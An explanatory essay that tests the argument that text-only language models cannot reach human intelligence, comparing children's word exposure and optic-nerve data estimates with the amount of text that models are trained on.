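# Comparing a child's learning data with a language model's, as an argument against text-only AI

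## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. A young child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words, while also taking in sights, sounds and touch that the models never receive. Several researchers and critics of the AI industry cite one of these differences to argue that a system trained only on text cannot reach human-level intelligence.

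The best-known proponent of this argument is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta until he left to build a different kind of system. On 30 November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported his current version of it from a recent interview. He said that a typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes, would cover almost all the publicly available text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve has carried roughly the same amount of data in that time. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems have to learn to understand the real world. He had made much the same argument to an audience in India in February, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial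 general intelligence* (2026), adding that people upload as much data to YouTube in about half an hour.

### Terms

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of a word. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. LeCun rounds this up to one word, which makes little difference at this scale.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. Developers repeat this over the whole corpus. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because it already contains the right answer. Learning to predict hidden or later parts of the data from the rest is called self-supervised learning.

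In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun explains the hope behind training a system to predict data, which is that a system that predicts well will have learned the data's underlying structure. He spent at least ten years trying to make this work for video and was surprised when it worked for text first. Text is easier because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word, while no one knows how to do the same for each possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks infants learn about the world in a broadly similar way, without labels. He says most six-month-olds have not yet worked out that unsupported objects fall, and ten-month-olds have. If the infant and the model both learn from unlabelled data, it makes some sense to compare how much data each gets.

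A text-only model is trained only on written text, without images, sound, video or physical interaction. A multimodal model learns from text together with images, sound or video. LeCun's conclusion concerns text-only models, which limits its reach, because developers were already adding vision to language models when he discussed the subject in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He dismissed those extensions as "hacks" because nobody had trained such systems to understand the world from video. He also argues that predicting video pixel by pixel cannot work. He may be right, but these are claims about training methods, and a count of bytes does not support them.

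Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives an example from the computer game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year, while the program AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster level after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. Any such comparison depends on what counts as data. Counting hours of play looks easy for StarCraft, though it leaves out what the human player already knew, such as what a map and an enemy are. Deciding what to count is much harder for a child learning a language, and most of the problems with the arguments below come from that difficulty.

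### The word-count argument

One argument holds that the child gets far less than the model and does at least as well. A clear example is *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a computer-science website at Wellesley College whose author has a four-year-old and a baby at home. The essay allows a child 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day over four years, which comes to about 105 million words, and calls even this a ludicrous overestimate. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

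1. A child understands and speaks a language after hearing at most about a hundred million words.
2. A language model needs vastly more text than that to become fluent. (On LeCun's figures for the model, the ratio is above a hundred thousand to one.)
3. A learner that needs so much more data to reach the same skill lacks some capacity for learning that the child has.
4. That capacity is part of general intelligence, and adding more text will not supply it.
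5. Therefore larger text-only models will not reach human-level intelligence.

The essay defends the fourth step almost by definition. Its reasoning is that the ability to learn is an important part of what people mean by intelligence, so a system that learns badly has at best a narrow kind. The second step is weaker, because the counts show how much text developers use, not how much a model needs. A company that wants its chatbot to know tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages will train it on all the text available, whether or not 0.01% of that text would have been enough to teach it English grammar. The Wellesley essay does claim that the underlying technique cannot learn a language from only millions of tokens. Researchers can test that claim by training models on as many words as a child encounters.

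People who accept that the gap is real still disagree about what follows from it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares two such views. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap shows that much better learning algorithms have yet to be found, and he guesses that human-level AI might then need no more hardware than one gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it shows that human-level AI is not close at all, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both think current systems lack something fundamental, but the word count can't be used to predict whether someone will find it next year or in fifty years.

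The word-count argument resembles an older one in linguistics. In 1980 Noam Chomsky gave the name "poverty of the stimulus" to the claim that the sentences children hear would fit several different grammars, and yet children settle on the right one. In the English passive, for example, a speaker can turn "I believe the dog to be hungry" into "The dog is believed to be hungry". A child who heard only sentences like these could infer a rule about word order (bring the first noun after the verb to the front) or a rule about structure (bring the whole noun phrase to the front). The two rules give different results only in longer sentences. Applied to "I believe the dog's owner to be hungry", the word-order rule would produce "The dog is believed's owner to be hungry", which no English speaker says. Children may seldom hear the longer sentences that would show which rule is right. Chomsky inferred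 that they are born with a bias towards structural rules that is specific to language. Other linguists, including Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, dispute how poor the input is, and the debate is still open.

Chomsky's argument is about the kind of evidence children get, while the word-count argument is about the amount. A child could hear ten times as many short sentences and still have no evidence for choosing between the two rules. The conclusions differ too, since Chomsky was arguing for inborn knowledge of language and was not objecting to text as such. But it is easy to move from one argument to the other, as Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) do when they list the child's limited experience and lack of explicit training among the facts that, in their view, neural networks built without linguistic theory cannot accommodate. A fluent model trained on trillions of tokens doesn't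 answer their objection, because no child gets that many, but a model that learned the structural rule from a hundred million words would be much harder for them to dismiss.

### The sensory-bandwidth argument

LeCun's comparison goes the other way. His child is rich in data, richer than the model or at any rate as rich:

1. The largest text-only models train on about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is nearly all the public text there is.
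2. By the age of four a child has received at least that many bytes through the eyes alone.
3. A byte of vision and a byte of text are comparable as material to learn from.
4. The child's bytes teach it how objects, space and causes work, and text conveys very little of this.
5. Therefore a system trained on text alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun does not state the third premise, but the comparison cannot support his argument without it. In the 2024 interview, Lex Fridman challenged this premise, suggesting that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may contain far more information than a byte of raw vision, perhaps enough to build an understanding of the physical world. LeCun responded with the fourth premise instead, saying that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one, because any such environment is much richer than what language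 can express.

The figures LeCun gave Fridman put the child ahead by a factor of about fifty, a lead large enough to argue from quantity alone. His 2026 figures make the two roughly equal. Equal amounts of data can't explain why one learner should understand the world and the other should not, so the explanation has to come from what the data are about. The byte count still shows that the supply of text is nearly exhausted while video is close to unlimited, and it corrects the impression that a model which has "read the whole internet" must have seen more than any person. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he argues that the child's video is redundant but dense with information about how the world works. The figure of 10¹⁴ bytes neither supports nor undermines that claim, because it measures the amount of data and not its content.

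LeCun had earlier made the case from what language can convey, without comparing byte counts. In *AI and the limits of language*, published in the magazine Noema in August 2022, Browning and LeCun argue that language models are limited by language itself. Every way of representing things keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good at describing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, but poor at describing irregular shapes, movement and bodily skill. Reading a musical score, for example, is different from hearing the piece or being able to play it. They also call language a "very low-bandwidth" channel, because speakers leave most things unsaid when listeners already share an understanding of the world. A model that has only the words gets what they call a shallow understanding, like that of a student who has mastered a subject's jargon and little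 else. They conclude that such a system, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe", will never approximate human intelligence.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that these systems had an attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph, and that a model could explain long division without being able to do it. Neither is true of current models. Their central claim, that text is the wrong kind of material, does not depend on those examples. But such examples keep going out of date, which is some reason to want a test of the claim that doesn't rely on listing current models' failures.

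### Where the two arguments conflict

The word-count argument depends on the child learning from very little data, while the sensory-bandwidth argument depends on the child having received an enormous amount. If sensory bytes count as training data, a four-year-old has had about as much data as a leading model. The ratio of a hundred thousand to one shrinks to about one to one, and the child no longer shows an unusual efficiency that has to be explained. If only words count, the child does learn from very little, but the 16,000 hours of vision drop out of the comparison and the sensory-bandwidth argument loses its main premise.

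LeCun slides from one to the other in the Fridman interview. He first credits the four-year-old with more data than a language model, and a few minutes later asks why language models cannot learn to drive in 20 hours "like any 17-year old", and what architecture they must be missing. By his own accounting, the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of visual data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the same objection to the driving example in general: people take their driving lessons after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Byrnes, replying to the essay, accepts this and offers a better version of the challenge. No known algorithm, he says, could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. This version compares learners with the same data, so it avoids the conflict. But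 it doesn't use the ratio between a child's data and a model's, and it counts against current learning methods in general, not against text in particular.

A defender of both arguments has a good answer, which Browning and LeCun come close to giving. It is that a child needs few words because it has already learned about the world from the large number of bytes its senses take in. By the time a toddler hears "cup", it has seen, held and dropped a great many cups, and only has to attach a label to something familiar. The model has to work out what cups are from the words that appear around "cup", which takes a great deal of text. Browning and LeCun call non-linguistic understanding "the ground that makes language useful".

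The answer removes the contradiction but undermines step 3 of the word-count argument. If the senses explain why the child needs so few words, the word count shows only that the child has other data, not that it has a better way of learning. Without step 3, the word-count argument becomes the sensory-bandwidth argument with an extra observation. Chomsky would instead explain the child's need for so few words by what it is born with, and someone who accepts his explanation doesn't need the 16,000 hours to account for it.

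Separating the skills preserves more of both arguments. Watching cups fall may teach a child a lot about gravity but nothing about the English passive. Sensory data could then count towards knowledge of the physical world but not towards grammar, which the child would still be learning from remarkably little data. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) draws a similar line. He credits language models with "formal linguistic competence", the implicit knowledge of a language's rules, but judges that they fall far short in "functional" competence, which joins language to causal reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. Citing brain-imaging studies and models trained on child-sized datasets, he too concludes that language alone is not enough to build thinking machines.

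Unlike the bare ratios, these explanations can be tested. If sight is what lets children learn language from so few words, children born blind should need noticeably more words or learn their language less well, and a model trained on pictures and text should need less text than one trained on text alone. If children instead rely on an inborn bias towards the right kind of grammar, a general-purpose network trained on as many words as a child hears should get the grammar wrong, with or without pictures.

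## How many words a child hears and a model reads

Researchers who want to train a model on as many words as a child hears have to estimate that number, because nobody has a complete count for a whole childhood. They take a rate in words per hour from recordings made in families' homes, then multiply it by an assumed number of waking hours and by months or years. The totals depend on those assumptions as much as on the recordings.

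### Recordings and word counters

In the older studies, an observer sits in the home with a tape recorder, usually for an hour at a time, and someone later transcribes every word. In most newer ones, the child wears a small recorder all day and software estimates how many words adults spoke nearby. The best-known program, LENA, picks out the stretches of sound that are probably adult speech and estimates a word count from their acoustic properties, without recognising the words themselves. This is hard to do well because words run together in speech, as *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) explains. On four collections of English recordings, a rival program called ALICE had an average error 17 percentage points lower than LENA's. Errors of that size matter when comparing two families, but much less when comparing a child with a language model.

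Betty Hart and Todd Risley published the most famous study as a book in 1995. They visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the child turned three, and transcribed more than 1,300 hours of talk by hand. *The Early Catastrophe*, an extract that the American Federation of Teachers published in 2003, gives the average number of words a child heard in an hour: 2,153 in 13 professional families, 1,251 in 23 working-class families and 616 in six families on welfare. Over the 14-hour waking day that Hart and Risley assumed, those rates come to about 30,000, 17,500 and 8,600 words a day. By the age of four, the totals are nearly 45 million, 26 million and 13 million. The difference between the top and bottom groups became known as the "30 million word gap".

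Six families are a small sample of a social class. Parents also chose the hour of the visit, according to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, and an hour set aside for a visitor with a tape recorder is probably not typical. Hart and Risley accepted that their totals might be inaccurate, but not that they might be off by a factor of ten.

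In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues at LENA, the organisation behind the software, published a much larger study using day-long recordings. According to WBGO (2018), an American public radio station, the study collected nearly 50,000 hours of sound from 329 families with children between two months and four years old. The children heard roughly 12,000 to 13,000 adult words in a 12-hour day, which would come to about 18 million by the age of four. The gap between high-income and low-income families at that age was about 4 million words, compared with Hart and Risley's 30 million. Gilkerson's team found a gap close to 30 million only when they compared the most talkative 2% of families with the quietest 2%.

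Sperry and colleagues also disputed the original figures. They analysed recordings from five poor and working-class communities and called the result a "failed replication". The lowest-income children in South Baltimore, for instance, heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley had reported. The dispute is serious for anyone designing help for poor families, but it matters less for a comparison with language models, since all of these averages imply that a child has heard tens of millions of words by age four.

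### One estimate, step by step

The Stanford psychologist Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, sets out the whole calculation:

1. The hand-transcribed data from Hart and Risley's study and Sperry's give an average of 1,537 words an hour of adult speech to the child. This is a geometric mean, so a few very talkative homes do not pull it up much.
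2. A child is awake for 12 hours a day, or about 365 hours a month.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 561,000 words a month.
4. If the rate stays constant, the child has heard about 20 million words by the age of three, 27 million by four and 34 million by five.

The fourth step assumes that the rate stays the same as the child grows. Frank checked this against four other sets of recordings and found no significant trend between 8 and 36 months. Families differ a great deal. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.71 times as much, or about 35 million words by age three, while a child one standard deviation below hears about 12 million. The Wellesley essay's deliberately generous figure of 105 million words by age four is about four times Frank's average for that age.

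Estimates of how many words a child hears vary considerably with the assumed length of the day. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that infants are awake for only nine hours a day. This gives 7.1 million words a year for Hart and Risley's professional families, compared with 11.2 million from the same recordings under Hart and Risley's own assumption of 14 hours. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) varies both the hours and the number of words per hour. A learner hears 142 million words by age 18 at 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, but 32 million at 600 words an hour for eight hours a day. Both totals are within the range of published estimates.

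Frank summarises the evidence as 100,000 to 1 million words heard a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. The top of his monthly range is close to the rate in Hart and Risley's professional families. At his own average rate, a child would hear 88 million words by the age of 13, so 100 million is a reasonable round number for that age. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, sets the same limit for its larger dataset. But neither Hart and Risley nor Gilkerson reported word counts for children older than four. The figure for a 13-year-old assumes that the toddler's rate stays roughly the same despite school, friends and television, and it leaves out everything the child reads.

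Some published totals are much higher. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate from Gilkerson's data and put a 13-year-old's exposure at between 100 million and 1 billion words. Gilkerson's average would give just under 60 million by that age. The 1 billion figure can't be right for speech, because it would require about 210,000 words a day, or nearly 300 a minute for 12 hours without a pause, which is twice the speaking rate that Dupoux assumes.

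### Whether overheard speech counts

Most of the studies so far concern English-speaking families in the United States, where adults talk to babies a lot, but in many other places adults talk to them much less. Tseltal Mayan mothers in Mexico carry their infants on their backs for much of the first year and rarely speak to them. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites an estimate that Tseltal children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to someone else. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports similar figures for Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru, with 3.9 minutes addressed to them and 16.3 to others. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* cites an observational study of the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, which estimated that young children hear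 about one minute an hour of speech addressed to them.

Few of these studies count words, so comparing them requires converting speech time into words. Dupoux assumes 0.4 seconds a word, or 150 words a minute. At that speed, a Tseltal child hears about 545 words an hour addressed to it, a quarter of the rate in Hart and Risley's professional families. Over a 12-hour day that makes 6,500 words, and overheard speech adds another 38,000, bringing the total to about 3,700 words an hour. Dupoux treats Hart and Risley's counts as speech to the child and scales them up to include overheard speech, which gives about 3,400 words an hour for children in the professional families. So the Tseltal child may hear as many words as the American one, though far fewer are addressed to it. The conversion is crude, partly because word length differs between languages, and I would not put much weight on the exact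 totals.

Dupoux's own survey includes a direct estimate of words for one low-input community, a rural Mayan village where an observer spent an hour a month with each of six children from the age of one to three. From the number of utterances, Dupoux calculated that a child heard about 4.5 million words a year, 2.1 million of them addressed to the child, or 12,400 and 5,800 words a day. He warns readers to take such conversions "with a large grain of salt". One reason for caution is that his figure implies about 180 utterances an hour addressed to the child, while *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* gives 55 for toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan community, compared with 605 in Chicago.

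Even deciding what a child has overheard is difficult. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) analysed long recordings of Tsimane' children using several definitions of input. Their estimate was four times as high when they included overlapping speech, background speech and non-linguistic vocalisations as when they counted only clear, nearby speech.

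Researchers disagree about how much children learn from this overheard speech. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* states the more common view, that speech addressed to the child seems to be the best predictor of learning. In one study supporting this view, Weisleder and Fernald recorded 29 children at 19 months in low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Children whose families talked to them more had larger vocabularies, but the amount of speech they overheard made no detectable difference. Most of this research comes from Western societies where adults address children often, as *Input to the Language Learning Infant* acknowledges. Tseltal infants, by contrast, understand many words despite hearing few that are addressed to them. This makes it difficult to dismiss overheard speech altogether, although a few minutes an hour of direct speech may still account for most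 of their learning.

Leaving out overheard speech makes the child look about seven times as efficient in the Tseltal figures. The factor is nearly the same for the one Dutch child in Dupoux's survey, who heard 9.3 million words a year, 1.4 million of them addressed to the child. In North America the choice matters most for the youngest infants, because adults talk to one another less around older children (Bergelson, 2019). Including all speech seems fairer, because none of the text that a model trains on is addressed to the model either.

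### The model's total

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, this is about 11 trillion words. Mayer Martins and colleagues give the order of magnitude as 10 trillion words, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. LeCun's figure of 20 trillion tokens for a typical current model would be 15 trillion words. These figures are fairly close, at 10 to 15 trillion words. However, public figures for the newest models are scarce because many developers keep their totals secret, so this range may not hold for every leading model.

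The three-quarters rule is an average for ordinary English. In Frank's experiments, 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children came to 47 million tokens, or about half a word per token. A large model's training text also includes computer code and languages other than English. These complications could change the ratio by a factor of perhaps two, which is small compared with the factors that follow.

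### Three to five orders of magnitude, or more

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives the most-cited estimate of the gap, three to five orders of magnitude, so a model receives between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words as a person.

For human input, Frank used the same monthly range as in 2026. At 1 million words a month, a five-year-old has heard 60 million words and a 20-year-old about 200 million. Reading two or three books a week for most of 10 to 15 years could bring the 20-year-old's total to 400 million. At 100,000 words a month, a five-year-old has heard only 6 million. For the models, Frank used 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 1 trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla, and mentioned a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion for another company's model. The low end of his range compares GPT-3 with the 20-year-old who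 reads heavily, and the high end compares Chinchilla with the five-year-old who has heard 6 million words.

He compared tokens with words directly. The table below converts the tokens to words first and adds Llama 3.1. Each ratio is the number of words the model trained on for every word the person encountered.

| Person | Words encountered | GPT-3 (375 billion words) | Llama 3.1 (11 trillion words) |
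|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, 100,000 words a month | 6 million | 63,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Five-year-old, 561,000 words a month | 34 million | 11,000 | 330,000 |
| Five-year-old, 1 million words a month | 60 million | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| BabyLM limit, about age 13 | 100 million | 3,800 | 110,000 |
| Avid reader aged 20 | 400 million | 940 | 28,000 |

Frank's range was right for the models he chose but is now too low. For Llama 3.1, the gap ranges from about four and a half to more than six orders of magnitude. Using LeCun's figure for a typical current model would make every ratio in the last column a third larger.

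The choice of model makes the largest difference to the ratio, since replacing GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 multiplies it by 30. The choice of child changes it by a factor of ten. Counting the words heard in the same talkative household up to age 20 instead of age five cuts the ratio to roughly a quarter, and counting books as well as speech can halve it again. Someone using defensible data can therefore get a large ratio by comparing the latest model with a small child in a quiet home, or a small ratio by comparing an old model with a well-read adult.

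Which model suits the word-count argument depends on the question. If the question is how much text a model needs to learn a language, the right choice is the smallest model that succeeds. The newest models exaggerate the gap, since GPT-3 could already write fluent English after training on a thirtieth of Llama 3.1's text. If the question is how much text it takes to reach adult performance across many subjects, a recent model is a better choice, but then the human should be an educated adult, not a four-year-old. Comparing a toddler with a model that can pass professional exams pairs one of the smallest human totals with the largest model total, although the two learners have not reached the same skill.

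Even the smallest ratio in the table is close to a thousand, and no plausible correction to the recordings would remove it. Frank offers three substantive explanations, which could all be partly true, and a fourth that concerns how researchers measure ability:

- Evolution may have equipped infants with some knowledge of objects and people, or with brains that acquire it quickly.
- Children can connect words to what they see, hear, touch, taste and smell.
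- Children take part in conversations, and adults often simplify what they say to them.
- Researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give language models harder ones.

He doubts that fairer tests would close the gap completely, because human adults pass most of the tests researchers set for language models despite having encountered far fewer words than the models.

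## How many bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes

LeCun estimates how much visual data a child has received by multiplying its waking time by the rate at which the optic nerves carry data from the eyes to the brain. He originally estimated that the child had received fifty times as much data as the language model. His later figures show no lead for the child, mainly because he cut the assumed rate per nerve fibre to a tenth of its original value.

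A byte is eight bits, enough to store one letter of English. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 10¹².

### LeCun's sum, version by version

In a December 2023 LinkedIn post quoted by Business Today, LeCun estimated how much data a two-year-old has received through the eyes. He assumed 12 waking hours a day, or about 32 million seconds over two years, and two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second. This gives 6×10¹⁴ bytes, or 600 terabytes. He wrote that a language model's training text was typically 10¹³ tokens, or about 2×10¹³ bytes, so the child had received 30 times as much data.

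A month later, LeCun (2024) redid the calculation for a four-year-old in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington on 24 January. He assumed 16,000 waking hours, about 11 a day, and kept the same number of fibres and the same rate per fibre. The child's total rose to 1.1×10¹⁵ bytes while the text stayed at 2×10¹³ bytes, and he concluded that the child had seen "50 times more data" than a language model. (The unrounded figure is 58.) He used the same numbers in the Fridman interview in March, giving the rate as 20 megabytes a second for all the fibres together. The Next Web (2024) repeated the factor of 50 in April.

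When LeCun gave the lecture again at Harvard on 28 March, he had added a line to his slides claiming that a child takes in more data than the model after only 300 hours. At 11 waking hours a day, a baby would reach 300 hours before it was a month old, and by six months it would have about seven times as much data as the model. Yet LeCun also says that most six-month-olds don't yet know that unsupported objects fall, so on his own figures a learner can have far more bytes than a language model and still not understand gravity.

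Between the spring of 2024 and early 2026, LeCun dropped the factor of 50 from his comparison. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take" and both the child's visual data and the model's text at about 10¹⁴ bytes. One megabyte a second for 16,000 hours is 58 terabytes, which is 10¹⁴ bytes only to the nearest power of ten. IT之家 reported a version with two megabytes a second, which comes to about 100 terabytes. The Decoder also reports him saying that the child takes in about as much visual data as the largest models take in text. He repeated the claim at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, where, according to The Next Web, he said that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text.

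The table shows each step of the calculation. The last column follows IT之家's report, in which LeCun gives no rate per fibre, so the rate shown is his two megabytes divided by the same two million fibres.

| | December 2023 | Early 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Waking hours | 8,760 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes a second per fibre | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes a second, both eyes | 20 million | 20 million | 2 million |
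| Child's total, in bytes | 6×10¹⁴ | 1.1×10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Text total, in bytes | 2×10¹³ | 2×10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Child's bytes for each byte of text | 30 | 50 | 1 |

LeCun drew the same conclusion in every version, although the child's lead shrank by a factor of about 50 between early 2024 and the later version. The lower fibre rate accounts for a factor of ten and the larger text total for a factor of five. The child would still be about 12 times ahead if he had updated only the text, and about six times ahead if he had corrected only the fibre rate.

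### Checking the text total

LeCun's figure for text is also inexact. He says a typical model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each make 60 terabytes, not 100. Thirty trillion tokens would come closer, at 90 terabytes. With 20 trillion, the model receives about half as many bytes as his four-year-old. The two amounts are still "about the same" for a rough estimate, but part of the match comes from rounding.

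The number of bytes per token depends on how a computer stores the text. Developers usually convert each token into a number that gives its place in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes are enough to number 65,536 entries, and a larger vocabulary needs three. The same text stored as letters takes more room, because a typical English token is four or five characters long. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post that makes a similar estimate for adults, uses five bytes per token. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens take 100 terabytes. LeCun's total is therefore reasonable for text stored as letters, but it doesn't follow from the three bytes he mentions.

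The early versions had a bigger inconsistency, in the amount of text a language model is trained on. LeCun used ten trillion tokens for the comparison with the child, but on another slide in both 2024 lectures he gave the training data of language models as "1 to 2 trillion tokens", with Llama 2, ChatGPT and others as examples. With that amount, the child would have received between 290 and 580 times as much data as the model. His estimates of how long a person would need to read the training text vary in the same way, from 20,000 years in December 2023 to 170,000 years in January. The January figure is right for ten trillion tokens, at the 250 words a minute and eight hours a day that he assumes. At that rate, a person would read only about 1.2 trillion tokens in 20,000 years.

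Only part of the fivefold increase in the text total came from models training on more text. The number of tokens doubled, if we use his figure for a typical model. The rest of the increase came from counting three bytes per token instead of two and from rounding 60 terabytes up to 100.

### Where the rate for a fibre comes from

LeCun's 2024 slides give no source for ten bytes a second. The best-known measurement, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006), is much lower.

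Koch and colleagues recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its output cells, called ganglion cells, each send one fibre down the optic nerve and signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The researchers showed the retinas films of natural scenes, with motion that imitated passing objects, the animal's own movement, and the jumps and small tremors of its eyes.

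Counting spikes does not show how much a cell transmits. A cell that fired steadily whatever was on the screen would send nothing useful, and neither would one that fired at random. To separate signal from noise, the researchers repeated each film, which lasted 20 to 27 seconds, between 60 and 100 times. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They divided time into steps of five thousandths of a second and noted whether the cell fired in each.
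2. They measured how varied the firing patterns were over the course of the film.
3. They measured how much the patterns varied between showings at the same moment of the film. The picture was identical each time, so this variation was noise.
4. They subtracted the noise from the total. What remained was the part of the firing that depended on the picture, in bits per second.

The averages for the different types of ganglion cell ranged from 6 to 13 bits a second. To estimate the total for the whole nerve, the researchers multiplied each type's average by the estimated number of cells of that type. About 6,000 cells of the fastest type, for example, sent 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 together. Roughly 30% of the fibres belonged to unidentified types, which the researchers assigned an average rate of 9 bits a second. The total for all 100,000 or so fibres was about 875,000 bits a second,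 or 8.75 bits (slightly more than one byte) per fibre.

The researchers extrapolated the human figure from guinea pigs. People have about ten times as many ganglion cells, so the researchers calculated that a human eye would send roughly 10 million bits a second, Live Science reported. This assumes that a human fibre carries as much as a guinea pig's. Without the rounding, the figure is 8.75 million bits a second for one eye, or 2.2 megabytes a second for two, which is close to LeCun's later figure of two megabytes. A reader who checked LeCun's numbers in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* had already found the 8.75 million figure and noted that it would divide the child's total by ten.

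LeCun's original rate of ten bytes, or 80 bits, a second looks far too high for a single fibre. Koch and colleagues also calculated the most that a cell could transmit at its average firing rate if there were no noise and no predictable patterns in its firing. The limit was about 20 bits a second for the slower types and 40 for the faster ones, so LeCun's rate was double the higher limit. The cells achieved around 30% of their limits. LeCun may have started from a figure of about ten bits and written bytes by mistake, which would roughly account for the error, but this is only a guess.

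A mouse's retinal cells send only slightly more information in the living animal than in a laboratory dish. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second for cells in awake mice and 6.2 for cells in removed retinas. The cells in awake mice fired much more often, but each spike carried less information. Mice are no closer to humans than guinea pigs are, but a second species and a different way of recording led to nearly the same result of about one byte a second per fibre.

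Other experiments give a wider range. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites a study in which rabbit cells transmitted only 2 or 3 bits a second, though they were responding to simple flashes of light. It also cites averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells. If every human fibre carried 21 bits a second, a four-year-old would have received about 300 terabytes, about a quarter of LeCun's original total.

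All of these totals probably count some information more than once. Koch and colleagues added up the fibres as if each were independent, which they acknowledge is not true. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals partly repeat each other. Doubling the figure for two eyes adds more repetition, because both eyes usually see nearly the same thing. Although one byte a second is a fair estimate for each fibre, two megabytes a second is probably too high for the total the brain receives.

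### Low, middle and high totals

*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a much lower estimate. About 10¹⁰ bits a second arrive at the retina, but only about a million leave through the optic nerve. Each nerve has about a million fibres, so that is about one bit a second per fibre. The review takes these figures from earlier work and gives them only as powers of ten, so they are rougher than Koch's measurements.

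At the other extreme, some estimates count the data before the retina compresses them. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* assumes 130 million light-sensitive cells at ten bits a second each, or 162.5 megabytes a second in total. Since one eye has roughly that many cells, the rate for two eyes would be 325 megabytes a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) similarly estimates that the senses gather at least a gigabit a second. The forum post also includes hearing, touch, smell and taste, but vision makes up 96% of its total, so by this count a child born blind would miss nearly all of the data.

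The next table applies each of these rates to LeCun's 16,000 hours. The last two columns compare the result with the smallest and largest text totals he has used.

| Assumption | Both eyes, per second | Total by age four | Compared with 20 TB of text | Compared with 100 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 bit a second per fibre | 0.25 MB | 14 TB | 0.7 times | 0.14 times |
| Middle: 8.75 bits, from Koch and colleagues | 2.2 MB | 126 TB | 6 times | 1.3 times |
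| LeCun's rate of 2023 and 2024: 80 bits | 20 MB | 1,150 TB | 58 times | 12 times |
| High: all light-sensitive cells, 10 bits each | 325 MB | 18,700 TB | 940 times | 190 times |

The highest total is about 1,300 times the lowest. Other uncertainties are small by comparison. Replacing LeCun's 11 waking hours a day with 16, or with the nine that Dupoux assumes for infants, changes the total by less than half.

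The middle row is the best available estimate of how much data travels from a child's eyes to its brain, which is the quantity LeCun asks about. The high row measures what the eye's receptors pick up. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the eye discards most of that data, about 99.9% by the commenter's estimate, and a brain cannot learn from signals that never reach it.

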